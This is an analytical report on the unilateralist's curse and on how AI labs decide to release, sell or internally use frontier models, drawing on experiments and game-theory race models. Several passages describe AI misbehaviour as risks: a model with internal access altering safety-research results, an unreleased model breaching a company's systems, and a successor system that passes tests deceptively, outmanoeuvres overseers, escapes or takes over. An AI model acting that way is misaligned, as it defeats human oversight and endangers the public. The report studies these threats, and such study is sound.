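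Among careful actors, the risk of a harmful step may fall as the group grows, or settle at a level that depends on the stakes and the quality of the evidence. Showing that some company or government will wrongly take a step therefore requires knowing how they decide, as well as how many of them could take it.

But careful reasoning alone does not remove the problem. In the signal model with equal stakes and 75% accuracy, careful actors still take the bad step more than 40% of the time, no matter how many there are. If the 15 actors pooled their signals in a majority vote, they would be wrong less than 2% of the time. Most of the loss therefore arises because they cannot combine what they know.

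### Jurors who can block a conviction

A jury that must be unanimous to convict is a good test of whether real people make the correction, because any juror can veto a conviction by voting to acquit. A juror's vote changes the outcome only if all the others vote to convict, and in that case their votes are evidence of guilt. A careful juror should therefore sometimes vote to convict even when their own evidence points to innocence.

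In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000) gave laboratory groups of three or six people a decision like a jury's. Each person had private information about the right answer. They compared majority rule with unanimity, and tested voting with and without deliberation beforehand.

When conviction required a unanimous vote, a large fraction of the participants voted to convict even though their own information suggested innocence, roughly as Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model predicts. This suggests that many people can take into account when their vote would matter, at least in a small group with clear rules.

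The groups' verdicts fitted the theory less well. The model predicts that juries will convict more innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule, because jurors overcompensate for the unanimity requirement. In the experiment, juries convicted fewer innocent defendants under unanimity. Guarnaschelli and colleagues could explain both the individual votes and the verdicts once they allowed for human error.

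Errors matter especially when one person can decide the outcome. Just as one mistaken vote to acquit blocks a conviction under a unanimity rule, however carefully the other jurors have reasoned, one mistaken decision to act is enough when any actor can take a step alone. A group of mostly careful actors may therefore take harmful steps more often than they would in equilibrium. The experiment did not directly test the case where any one actor can act alone.

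### Companies bidding for oil

Oil companies face a similar problem with far more money at stake. Hendricks, Pinkse and Porter (2003), in *Empirical Implications of Equilibrium Bidding in First-Price, Symmetric, Common Value Auctions*, studied the US government's sales between 1954 and 1970 of offshore drilling leases in areas where nobody had yet drilled. Companies could pay for seismic surveys but could not drill exploratory wells, so they had to base their bids on uncertain estimates of how much oil and gas was there.

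The companies often shared their raw data. Typically six of them split the cost of surveying about fifty blocks of seabed, then interpreted the results separately. Even with the same data, their interpretations differed considerably, and so did the tracts they chose to bid on.

The researchers used drilling costs and production records up to 1991 to compare bids with what each tract turned out to be worth. Their sample contained 1,260 tracts, and they focused on the twelve companies and consortia that bid most often. The winning bid averaged $6.2 million in 1982 dollars, while the tracts brought in an average of $10.5 million after royalties and other costs. Winners therefore made an average of $4.3 million per tract, before the cost of surveys and bid preparation.

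The companies' average profit does not prove they understood the winner's curse, since they might have made more by bidding less. Hendricks and colleagues therefore compared tracts with more than six potential bidders to tracts with six or fewer. Winning against many rivals is stronger evidence that the winner overestimated a tract's value than winning against few. If companies had ignored this, their profits should have been much lower on the more competitive tracts, but average profits were about the same in both groups.

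Among the less competitive tracts, those that a large company won with a bid of $1 million were worth roughly $2 million less, on average, than all the tracts that received such a bid. Companies still bid less than the average value of the tracts they won, at every level of bidding the researchers examined. The data also ruled out a model in which companies ignored what winning implied about a tract's value.

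A stricter test found that the companies bid in line with equilibrium on the more competitive tracts but bid too high on the less competitive ones, where they overestimated what the tracts were worth.

This is evidence that experienced organisations can correct for being the most optimistic, because a tract's oil is worth about the same to any company and each has its own uncertain estimate of that value. But the companies lost their own money when they bid too much, and they could learn from hundreds of other tracts. Actors in a unilateralist situation often don't bear the losses from their own mistakes and have few similar cases to learn from.

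### Teams that want different temperatures

Abatayo, Bosetti and colleagues (2020), in *Solar geoengineering may lead to excessive cooling and high strategic uncertainty*, tested a situation close to the example of the twenty nations. They put 144 students at the University of Bologna in teams of two, with each team representing a country. The instructions never mentioned the climate. In the main part of the experiment, groups of six teams played fifteen rounds. In each round, every team chose how much to contribute to a shared total, which stood for the amount of cooling.

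Two of the six teams did best with a total of 2, two with a total of 6, and two with a total of 10. A team lost 10 points for every unit between the total and its ideal, and 4 points for every unit it contributed. The best total for the group was 6, but a team whose ideal was 10 could raise the total on its own and would gain by doing so.

The total contribution averaged 9.8, almost exactly what the most eager teams wanted. Those teams made 86% of the contributions, and the group earned only 82% of what it could have. Economists call this free-driving, because the actor that wants the most of something sets the level for everyone.

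The outcome resembles the unilateralist's curse, but the cause is different. All the teams knew exactly what each total would be worth to them and to everyone else, so the keenest teams did not misjudge the value of cooling but had different interests from the others. Supposing that everyone else had declined would have taught them nothing, so raising their threshold would not have corrected an error. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether people can correct for misplaced optimism, but it does show that accurate information is not enough to prevent this outcome when actors want different things.

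In half of the sessions, teams could also undo each other's work by contributing negative amounts. The average total fell to 5.97, almost exactly the group's best level of 6. Yet the groups earned only 34% of what they could have. The total swung widely from round to round and was exactly 6 in only 4.4% of cases. Abatayo and colleagues attribute about two-thirds of the loss to these swings and the rest to teams spending points on cancelling each other out. The swings shrank as the teams gained experience but never disappeared.

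## When one lab deploys for everyone

A company that has trained a new AI model can use it for its own work, sell access to it, or publish its weights so that anyone can run it. It can do any of these alone, but the unilateralist's curse applies to some of them better than others. In 2026 Anthropic used one model internally, shared it with selected organisations, declined to sell it to anyone else, and published its reasons.

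### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, and said it would not make the model generally available. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's tests, attributes this decision largely to the model's hacking skills. Without human help, Mythos Preview could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws that a program's makers do not yet know about) in major operating systems and web browsers. This ability could help defenders fix flaws, but also help attackers break in.

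Anthropic therefore gave defenders a head start, under terms that limited them to cybersecurity work. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists eleven other launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software received access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, and $4 million in donations to groups that work on open-source security.

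No rule required Anthropic to hold Mythos Preview back. The system card states in a footnote that the decision did not stem from the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary policy on catastrophic risks. Anthropic's formal assessment was that catastrophic risks remained low, and that the risk from new kinds of chemical and biological weapons would stay low even if everyone could use the model. Another company with the same policy and the same test results could have released the model without breaking its own rules.

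Anthropic also admits that its estimates are uncertain. Late in the evaluation, it discovered oversights that could have led it to underestimate the model's abilities. The model also reached the top of the scale on many objective tests, so the company had to rely more on subjective judgment. In the theory of the unilateralist's curse, this uncertainty means larger errors, which make it more likely that some lab will wrongly approve a release.

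Anthropic's staff had been using an early version since 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. The public got a version, Fable 5, on 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, the version for organisations that already had access to the Preview. Fable 5 passes certain requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

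OpenAI announced a comparable ability on 1 September, 21 weeks after Anthropic. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concludes that its Astra model can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Both companies were describing their own products, and OpenAI may have had the ability before it said so, so the 21 weeks are only a rough measure of Anthropic's lead.

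### What the next lab might decide

*The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed*, published in Just Security the same April, accepts that Anthropic's choices appear reasonable but objects that everyone else had to depend on them. The next lab's leaders could see the same capabilities and conclude that broad, rapid deployment was right.

The article does not mention the unilateralist's curse, but its reasoning is much the same. A more favourable estimate would be enough for the next lab to deploy, even if its motives were good and its evidence no worse.

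The law did little to prevent this. According to the article, California and New York require developers to disclose what their frontier models can do, but neither state's law lets regulators halt a deployment. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to reduce systemic risks without specifying by how much, so each company still decides what level of risk is acceptable.

Events have since weakened two parts of the argument. The article claims that no government could have stopped Anthropic from releasing the model, but two months later US export controls led the company to shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. OpenAI, the next lab to announce a comparable ability, was cautious too. Axios reported in June that it gave only vetted security researchers and government and corporate partners unrestricted access to its cyber-capable models.

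Two cautious labs are limited evidence, because the curse depends on the most optimistic lab with the capability. Access restrictions are also imperfect. Just Security cites reports, made only weeks after the announcement, that unauthorised users had got into Mythos and other Anthropic models.

### Publishing the weights

Publishing a model's weights is the closest of the three decisions to the example of the twenty nations and the sulfate aerosols. One developer can do it alone, and nobody can undo it. Just Security cites the Chinese lab DeepSeek, which published a model's weights in January 2025.

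It also matters little who publishes a model's weights. The same weights can do the same things whichever company trained them, and that company's safeguards may not last, because users can retrain the model. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for handling severe risks, testers are supposed to try such retraining when OpenAI plans to publish a model's weights, to see what an attacker could make the model do.

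Everybody learns of the decision at the same time, including labs that had chosen not to publish something similar. By then they can only prepare for the consequences.

### Selling access with safeguards

A lab that sells access can watch for misuse, tighten safeguards or switch the model off, but it cannot reverse an attack that a customer has already carried out or take back answers that a rival has used to train its own model.

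One lab is still enough to cause harm, because an attacker needs only one supplier. If five labs sell equally capable models and four have excellent safeguards, the attacker will go to the fifth. Each lab therefore has to decide how strict its safeguards should be, as well as whether to release the model. Anthropic's head of product management told Axios that the company was deliberately conservative with Fable 5, so some legitimate scientific and security work would also go to the weaker model. A more optimistic lab could sell a similar model with looser limits.

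The assumption that a step has the same value whoever takes it can fail when labs have different safeguards. A release by a lab with strong safeguards may do more good than harm, while a careless lab's release of an equally capable model may do more harm than good. Two labs can then reach different decisions and both be right. Outsiders will find it hard to distinguish this from a case where one lab is too optimistic, because they see the launch but cannot easily check how well the safeguards work.

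### Using a model inside the lab

A model can affect outsiders before its release. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published the following month, OpenAI acknowledges that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as they become more capable.

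Models that speed up AI research are the larger worry. In a risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes how a model with powerful access inside an organisation could tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions, for example by altering the results of safety research. The lab could switch off such a model when it noticed the tampering, but by then the lab might have used false results to train a successor or approve safeguards. To undo this, it would have to find everything the model had influenced.

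Whether one lab can decide for everyone depends on the harm. A single lab could build a model that escapes its control, or gain such a lead that nobody else could check its power. But if its research only makes its own products somewhat better, other people can still respond in the usual ways, so the lab has not decided for them.

Outsiders know least about internal deployment. Before giving Mythos Preview to its staff, Anthropic held a 24-hour review to check that the model would not damage internal systems, and it published a report on that review six weeks later. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) treats internal deployment as a separate stage that requires a safety review first, but the reviewers it names are an internal advisory group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with Californian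 and European law, covers internal use in only some cases.

Anthropic's threshold for AI research shows how much depends on a lab's estimate. The company asks whether a model could compress two years of AI progress into one. It concluded that Mythos Preview could not, but with less confidence than for any earlier model.

| | Publishing weights | Selling access with safeguards | Using the model for AI research |
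|---|---|---|---|
| Is one lab enough? | Yes | Yes, if its safeguards fail | For some harms, such as losing control of a model |
| Can the lab undo it? | No | It can end access, but not reverse harm already done | It can stop, but the model's influence may remain |
| Does it matter who acts? | Little | Yes, because safeguards differ | Yes, because precautions and aims differ |
| Who knows? | Everyone | Everyone sees the launch, but few can check the safeguards | Mostly the lab itself |

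### What the labs want and what they can see

The unilateralist's curse also assumes that each actor is judging only the common good, but labs can gain privately from all three decisions. Selling access brings in revenue, internal use can give a lab an advantage over its rivals, and publishing weights can win users and influence. Adjusting for the curse alone would not correct for these incentives.

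Labs also share test suppliers, staff and assumptions, so their errors are not independent. When a lab publishes its reasons for holding back a model, as Anthropic did, it makes labs' estimates even more similar, but it also gives rivals evidence. A careful lab deciding whether to sell a similar model can read why another lab declined, instead of having to suppose that one did.

Inferring caution from a rival's inaction is much harder when labs use their models internally. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported that OpenAI has said it makes safety choices without knowing whether other labs apply comparable standards. If a rival has announced nothing, it may have decided against using an AI model for research, it may have no such model, or it may already be using one. Only the first would be the kind of reason for caution that the theoretical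 model of careful actors relies on.

### How many actors can take each step

The number of actors depends on the level of capability and changes from month to month. In April 2026 Anthropic was the only company in these accounts with a model that could hack as well as Mythos Preview, and by September OpenAI had announced one too. A looser standard, such as having a model near the frontier, would add Google DeepMind and perhaps Meta. A reasonable estimate is therefore that three or four companies could sell access to a frontier model, and one or two could sell access to a new capability in its first months.

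The same few companies could publish their weights on the first day. Other developers could publish comparable weights later, once they catch up. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. At that lag, open-weight models would have matched Mythos Preview in early August, four months after it was announced. But the estimate is for general capability, and open models could be further behind, or closer, on a particular skill such as hacking.

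Counting companies also leaves out anyone who might steal a model's weights and publish them. The number of actors who could release a model therefore depends partly on how well the labs protect their computers.

Internal use starts with the fewest actors, since only the lab that trained a model can use it at first. The number grows when the lab sells access, because customers can then use the model for their own AI research. It grows again when somebody publishes comparable weights, because anyone with enough computing power can then do the same. By releasing a model, one lab can therefore let many others decide whether to use it for AI research.

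In the basic model, all the actors can act at the same time. With AI, the leading lab often faces the decision alone for a while, and the others face it later, when they may know what happened to the first lab.

### Acting sooner

If several labs are going to release similar models anyway, the curse mainly affects when the first release happens. Suppose N labs will each release a model in the next 12 months. Their release dates are independent, and every date is equally likely.

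The probability that a particular lab has not released its model after t months is 1 − t/12. The probability that none of them has is

(1 − t/12)^N.

Adding up this probability over the whole year (integrating it from 0 to 12) gives the average wait for the first release:

12 / (N + 1) months.

| Number of labs | Average wait for the first release | Chance of a release within three months |
|---|---|---|
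| 1 | 6 months | 25% |
| 2 | 4 months | 44% |
| 3 | 3 months | 58% |
| 5 | 2 months | 76% |
| 11 | 1 month | 96% |

Suppose the best time for a release is in six months, when good safeguards will be ready. Each lab tries to wait until then, but some misjudge it and release too early, while others release too late. With five labs, the first release comes four months too soon on average, even though the labs' average date is exactly right.

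If the labs rely on the same evidence, their dates will be closer together and the first release will come later. If they all choose the same date, the average wait is six months, however many labs there are.

A few months matter a great deal when somebody needs the time to prepare, though they may not matter much if the harm is small and people can adapt. Suppose Project Glasswing's partners needed three months to fix the most serious flaws that Mythos Preview found. The chance that a comparable model became public before they finished would be 25% with one lab and 76% with five. The capability would reach the public within a year in both cases, but the attacks it made possible might fail with one lab and succeed with five.

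### When a rival's release changes the requirements

One lab's release can also make other labs less strict. OpenAI's April 2025 framework has a clause on "marginal risk", the risk that OpenAI's model would add to what already exists.

The clause applies to two levels of capability, High and Critical. A model at the High level significantly increases existing dangers of severe harm, such as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, and OpenAI requires safeguards before deploying it. A model at the Critical level creates a new kind of danger, and OpenAI also requires safeguards while developing it.

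If another developer builds or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support the claim that they are.

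The reasoning behind such a clause is sensible. If attackers can already get what they want from a rival's unprotected model, strict safeguards at OpenAI prevent less harm but still burden legitimate users. But the clause lets the least cautious lab influence how careful the others are. OpenAI must stay above the rival's standard, and how far above depends on its own judgment of the added risk.

In the basic model, suppose five labs consider a release worth −1, and the errors in their estimates are independent with a typical size of 1. If each lab decides by its own estimate, an average of 0.79 labs release the model. Suppose instead that once one lab has released, the others also release if their estimates are above −0.5, because they think the additional harm will be smaller. The chance of at least one release is still 57.8%, but the average number of releases rises by almost half, to 1.17.

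How much this matters depends on whether later releases do further harm. Once one developer has published a model's weights, a second copy of the same model changes little. But if several labs loosen safeguards on different products, attackers may gain new methods. Each lab can honestly judge its own contribution small, even if the contributions add up to serious harm.

Under the framework, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also considers the baseline risk from other companies' deployments when it judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. The framework does not apply the marginal-risk clause's conditions to that judgment, so a rival's release could make a borderline model look acceptable without any announced change in the requirements.

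Critics objected to the clause when OpenAI published it, as Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI's public summary, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), still included it in June 2026. The separate framework for legal compliance that OpenAI published in May 2026 has no such clause, but OpenAI described the Preparedness Framework at the time as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Free Press Journal, so the wording may change.

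Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview would be a poor reason for OpenAI to invoke the clause, because it came with safeguards and a short list of users. A comparable open-weight model would be a much better reason. If such models arrive about four months after the best closed ones, OpenAI might have to decide within months whether to invoke the clause for its strictest requirements on a new capability.

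### The case against delaying release

So far this report has covered the mistake of releasing a model too early. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a summer 2026 essay on an AI Futures Project blog, argues that holding a model back from the public can also be harmful if the lab keeps using it.

The essay's main concern is an AI system that takes over, either to pursue its own goals or on behalf of a few people. In the essay's simplified account, a lab uses a model internally to develop a more capable successor, then releases the successor, which takes over if it has both the desire and the ability. Although the catastrophe happens after the public release, the successor's goals depend on the model that helped to build it, so a safety test just before release would come too late.

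It would be hard to keep such a successor from the public in any case. It might appear safe in tests, or outmanoeuvre the people who wanted to hold it back. Competition would push the lab to release something so useful. Even if the lab withheld it, the system might escape, or somebody might steal it.

A long delay also has drawbacks. The public and most politicians would not see how capable AI had become, and would have less time to respond. A few people inside the lab would have abilities that nobody else had. Outside researchers could not study the best models or use them for safety work. According to the essay, sharing a model with selected partners, as Anthropic did, would leave most of these problems unsolved.

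The essay tentatively concludes that labs should not delay public release unless they also slow down development and internal use. It applies this to Mythos Preview, arguing that Anthropic should probably have released the model soon after training because models at that level pose little risk of a global catastrophe.

Misuse is the most obvious objection. The essay accepts that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term, when attackers would otherwise get new abilities before defenders were ready. It finds the effect over one to five years unclear, since gradual releases also help people understand the risks and let more defenders use the models. Axios reports that Anthropic found Mythos Preview needed only 31 minutes to write an attack on a known flaw in the core of Windows. A nine-week delay while defenders work on the flaws falls within the short term, when the essay expects delay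 to help. The risk of serious but less than catastrophic attacks could justify such a delay even if the essay is right about takeover.

The essay describes faster AI research as possibly the biggest downside of public release. Rivals can use a released model to automate their own research, or train their models on its answers. This brings dangerous systems closer and shrinks the leading lab's lead, which it might have used to be careful. The essay's guess is that the benefits of release outweigh this downside, but it has no measurements to support this. It also accepts that delaying public release could be worthwhile as a first step towards delaying internal use.

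If the essay is right, the curse is less of a worry for public releases and more of one for internal use. A release that does more good than harm needs only one willing lab, so a group of labs will rarely miss it. The dangerous mistake would be for one lab to hand its research over to a model it wrongly trusted. A lab that withholds a model from the public but lets its own researchers use it has already made the decision about internal use for everyone.

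For models that can fully or almost fully automate AI research, the essay therefore suggests that a lab reverse the usual order and release a model to the public before using it for its own research. Outsiders could then discover problems before the model helped build its successor. But a lab may learn whether a model is trustworthy partly by using it internally, so the essay proposes trying the model on less important work first.

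## Why one lab's restraint may change little

A lab that decides against releasing a model controls only its own model. The capability still reaches the public if another lab builds and releases something comparable. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished "best-shot" public goods, whose level depends on the largest single contribution, from "weakest-link" ones, whose level depends on the smallest. Keeping a capability unreleased resembles a weakest-link good, because every lab able to build it must hold back, so it is harder than releasing the capability, which takes only one lab.

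### The strongest effort and the weakest link

Hirshleifer was writing about public goods, which benefit everyone whether or not they helped to provide them. Economists traditionally assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of everyone's contributions. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, considered two other rules:

- Under the best-shot rule, the amount equals the largest single contribution. If several teams are looking for a vaccine that everyone will be able to use, what matters is how good the best one is.
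- Under the weakest-link rule, the amount equals the smallest contribution. If each landowner on a low-lying island builds one stretch of the sea wall, the lowest stretch determines how high a flood the island can withstand.

The release of an AI capability follows the best-shot rule, because the public gets whatever the most capable released model can do. Keeping a capability unreleased follows the weakest-link rule, because it works only if every lab that has the capability holds back. Hirshleifer notes that each person has a veto on the total under this rule. A single lab can therefore defeat a joint pause by carrying on, and the other labs cannot prevent the release by pausing.

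A lab that pauses alone therefore has no veto over the others. It only reduces the number of actors by one, which in the basic example lowers the risk from 57.8% with five actors to 49.9% with four. Even that overstates the effect if the lab that pauses had the lowest estimate, since it would have declined anyway. A promise to hold back changes the outcome only if the lab would otherwise have gone ahead.

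A pause by the leading lab can still give the world more time, up to the length of that lab's lead. If Anthropic had never built Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's schedule had stayed the same, the world would have gained roughly the 21 weeks between the two companies' announcements, while a pause by the third-place lab would have gained no time.

Under Hirshleifer's weakest-link rule, people have less reason to leave the work to others, because nobody else's effort can make up for their own. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) found in laboratory experiments that free riding was lowest under the weakest-link rule and highest under the best-shot rule. If AI labs wanted only to avoid a harmful release, each would have a strong reason to do its part.

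Unlike a landowner who leaves a gap in the sea wall, a lab that breaks a joint pause may gain customers, influence or a decisive lead. The original model of the unilateralist's curse doesn't include this rivalry.

### A race in which the catastrophe cancels out

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even a large danger may not make rivals hold back when everyone suffers the catastrophe regardless of who causes it. In his model, two players compete to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do all the cognitive work humans can. He mainly has the United States and China in mind, but says the players could also be companies.

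The player that deploys first is the leader, and the other is the follower. Their payoffs depend on five quantities:

- V is the value of the prize if the AGI is safe.
- π is the probability that it is safe.
- D is the cost of a catastrophe to each player if it is not.
- I is the leader's cost of investment.
- S is the follower's share of the prize.

The leader can expect

L = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I,

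and the follower can expect

F = SπV − (1 − π)D.

The expected cost of catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines. A player choosing between leading and following compares L with F, so this term cancels out. Leading becomes the better choice once the prize exceeds

I / ((1 − 2S)π).

D does not appear in this threshold, so making the catastrophe ten times worse would not change it.

Suppose the follower gets no share of the prize V, the probability of safety is 0.8, the investment is 10 and each player loses 50 in a catastrophe. The threshold prize for deploying ahead of the rival is 10 / 0.8, or 12.5. But the leader expects to gain from deploying only if 0.8V exceeds 20, the investment of 10 plus an expected catastrophe loss of 10, so the prize must be above 25.

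Tan calls the range of prizes between 12.5 and 25 the "suicide region". With a prize of 20, the leader's expected payoff is 16 − 10 − 10, or −4. The follower's is −10, because it faces the same risk of catastrophe with no chance of the prize. Each player would rather lose 4 than 10, so each tries to deploy first, even though both would be better off if nobody deployed.

If the harm from a catastrophe is 100 instead of 50, the players still deploy once the prize reaches 12.5, but the prize must now exceed 37.5 to make deployment worthwhile. The greater danger therefore widens the range of prizes for which they race at an expected loss. A higher probability of catastrophe does discourage deployment somewhat, because the leader is less likely to enjoy the prize. If the probability of safety fell to 0.4, the prize at which players deploy first would rise from 12.5 to 25.

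Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a country that does not strike first can expect to survive if its rival is also deterred. Waiting is then worth about zero instead of −10. With the same numbers, a first strike would be attractive only above 25, and that threshold would rise with the harm a war would do.

### The saviour premium

The players so far think that AGI would be equally safe in either's hands. Tan then lets a player believe that its own AGI would be safer than its rival's. With no prize for the follower, the advantage of leading becomes

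L − F = π_self V − I + D(π_self − π_rival).

Tan calls the last term the "saviour premium". It is the value a player places on reducing the risk of catastrophe by deploying before a less careful rival. D no longer cancels out here, but it pushes the player towards deployment.

Suppose the lab in the example rates its own probability of safety at 0.8 and its rival's at 0.7. The premium is 50 × 0.1, or 5, and the threshold falls from 12.5 to (10 − 5) / 0.8, or 6.25. If the harm from a catastrophe is 100 instead of 50, the premium is 10, which equals the whole investment, so the lab would deploy even if the prize were worth nothing. The lab is more willing to deploy when it thinks a catastrophe would be worse, because the premium grows with the harm.

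Tan sees this reasoning in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, each of whom has presented his own company as a safeguard against less trustworthy developers. They cannot all be right that theirs is the safest. But if two labs each rate their own safety at 0.8 and the other's at 0.7, both will deploy at a prize of 6.25.

### Is this the unilateralist's curse?

Tan claims that the formula for this lower threshold formalises the unilateralist's curse. In both cases a well-meaning actor takes a step that leaves everyone worse off, but the mechanisms differ.

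Bostrom and colleagues assume that a step has the same value whoever takes it. Tan's premium depends entirely on who takes the step, and it disappears when π_self equals π_rival. The curse comes from errors in estimates and grows with the number of actors, whereas Tan's players make no random errors and his thresholds do not depend on the number of actors. Two perfectly informed labs would therefore avoid the curse but still race in Tan's basic model.

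The two accounts also differ on what happens if an actor holds back. In the basic model of the curse, nothing happens if a decisive actor declines. In Tan's account, the follower holds back and then suffers the consequences of its rival's deployment. Tan treats the rival's acceleration as "the default" in a race already under way. The careful actor supposes that everyone else has declined, which makes no sense if the rival is about to act.

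The curse can still arise on top of the saviour premium, because each lab has to estimate how safe its rivals are. Suppose all the labs are equally safe at 0.8, but each misjudges its rivals' safety by a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. At a prize of 6.25, a lab will deploy if it rates its rivals at 0.7 or lower, which happens 15.9% of the time. Whether any lab deploys therefore depends on the one that most underrates its rivals. The chance that at least one lab deploys is 29.2% with two labs and 57.8% with five, the same as in the basic model.

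### How likely the rival is to deploy

Tan's result depends heavily on the assumption that the rival will deploy. Let q be the probability that it does so if the lab holds back, and suppose that otherwise nothing happens. The expected loss from holding back is then q(1 − π_rival)D, and the lab deploys if the prize exceeds

[I + (1 − π_self)D − q(1 − π_rival)D] / π_self.

| Chance that the rival deploys | Threshold if the rival seems equally safe (0.8) | Threshold if the rival seems less safe (0.7) |
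|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25 | 25 |
| 50% | 18.75 | 15.6 |
| 100% | 12.5 | 6.25 |

The expected harm from a catastrophe cancels out completely only in the bottom row, where the rival is equally safe. When the rival is certain to hold back, the lab counts that harm in full, and the saviour premium disappears because the rival poses no threat.

A lone pause can therefore matter by changing what rivals expect. If one of two equally safe labs pauses and the other believes it, the prize needed for the second lab to deploy rises from 12.5 to 25. The second lab will then hold back if the prize is 20, but will still deploy if it is 30. Convincing the second lab is difficult if the first can secretly resume work.

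Tan allows for this when he discusses verification. A player that can confirm its rival is far from being able to deploy no longer has to hurry, and can weigh the risk of catastrophe properly. But monitoring could backfire near the end of the race, because a player that learns its rival is about to succeed might rush out an unsafe system first.

Tan expects voluntary pause agreements to fail because they leave the payoffs unchanged, and he proposes two ways to change them. One is to make the leader forfeit money if it deploys without an independent safety certificate. The forfeit would have to be 2D, or 100 in the example, to make the leader count the harm to both players. He admits that nobody could post enough money to cover a global catastrophe. The other is to share the prize with the follower. If the follower received a third of it, neither player would deploy until the prize reached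 37.5, the point at which deployment becomes worthwhile for the two players together.

### When restraint can hold

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), reaches a less pessimistic conclusion from similar assumptions. It models two countries that each choose between developing AGI at a baseline speed and accelerating by sacrificing safety. The country that gets there first receives A, and the other receives B. If both choose the same speed, each has an equal chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country still gets there first with probability x, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both bear a shared loss c.

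When both hold back, each expects 0.5A + 0.5B. A country that accelerates alone expects (1 − x)A + xB − c. Accelerating alone is therefore unattractive if

c > (0.5 − x)(A − B).

The right-hand side is what a country gains from its better chance of being first. If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3, the gain is 0.2 × 80, or 16. The table shows a country's expected payoff when the shared cost is below 16 and when it is above 16.

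| What the two countries do | Payoff if c = 10 | Payoff if c = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 60 | 60 |
| This country alone accelerates | 66 | 46 |
| This country alone holds back | 34 | 14 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 30 |

With a shared cost of 10, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, so they end up with 50 each when they could have had 60 by both holding back. With a shared cost of 30, mutual restraint is stable, because a country that accelerated alone would get 46 instead of 60. But mutual acceleration is also stable, since a country that expects the other to accelerate gets 30 by accelerating too and only 14 by holding back.

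Tan agrees with Abraham and colleagues about what happens when the rival is certain to race. Holding back alone leaves a country 16 worse off in both columns, however large the catastrophe, because the other country's acceleration has already brought the shared harm on everyone. This is Tan's cancellation effect. Unlike Tan, Abraham and colleagues also consider a rival that might hold back, and in that case the size of the catastrophe matters a great deal.

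Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, similarly describe the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma. They argue that anyone who thinks superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage should also expect a race for it to be extremely dangerous, because the race could lead to war between great powers or loss of control over the AI. On this view, countries that care most about survival would prefer mutual restraint but lack confidence in each other.

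In practice, development takes years and brings returns along the way. Abraham and colleagues therefore add a version with many rounds, in which AGI fails to arrive in any given round with probability p. Restraint is stable if the interim return from holding back together exceeds the return from accelerating alone by more than

((1 − p) / p) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c].

With a shared cost of 10, the bracket equals 6. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, restraint holds only if the interim return from holding back is at least 0.67 higher than the return from breaking ranks. If the chance is 50%, it must be at least 6 higher, so restraint becomes harder as AGI gets closer. With a shared cost of 30, the bracket is −14 and the effect reverses. Restraint can then hold even if breaking ranks brings a higher interim return, by up to 1.6 at a 10% chance and up to 14 at a 50% chance, because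 the danger of breaking ranks is more immediate when AGI is near.

These results apply to countries that agree on the size of the risks. Labs often disagree about them, and a lab that estimates the shared harm at 10 will abandon a joint pause even if its rivals estimate it at 30. The most optimistic lab can then end the pause, which is an example of the unilateralist's curse.

### Slowing down instead of stopping

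Both models treat the choice as all or nothing, but a lab can also slow down, watch its rivals and speed up again. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two profit-maximising firms that can change their development speed at any time, from zero to a maximum of one. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, below that maximum. There is no risk until either firm's capability gets ahead of safety research. After that, a disaster could happen at any moment and permanently end both firms' profits.

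The more capable firm alone determines the risk, as in Hirshleifer's best-shot rule, so the immediate risk does not change if the second-place firm slows down.

A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at the smaller rate β. In the simplest version, the risk of disaster is a constant λ whenever capability is ahead of safety. Two cutoffs then determine whether the firms race or pace themselves, meaning that they advance only as fast as safety does:

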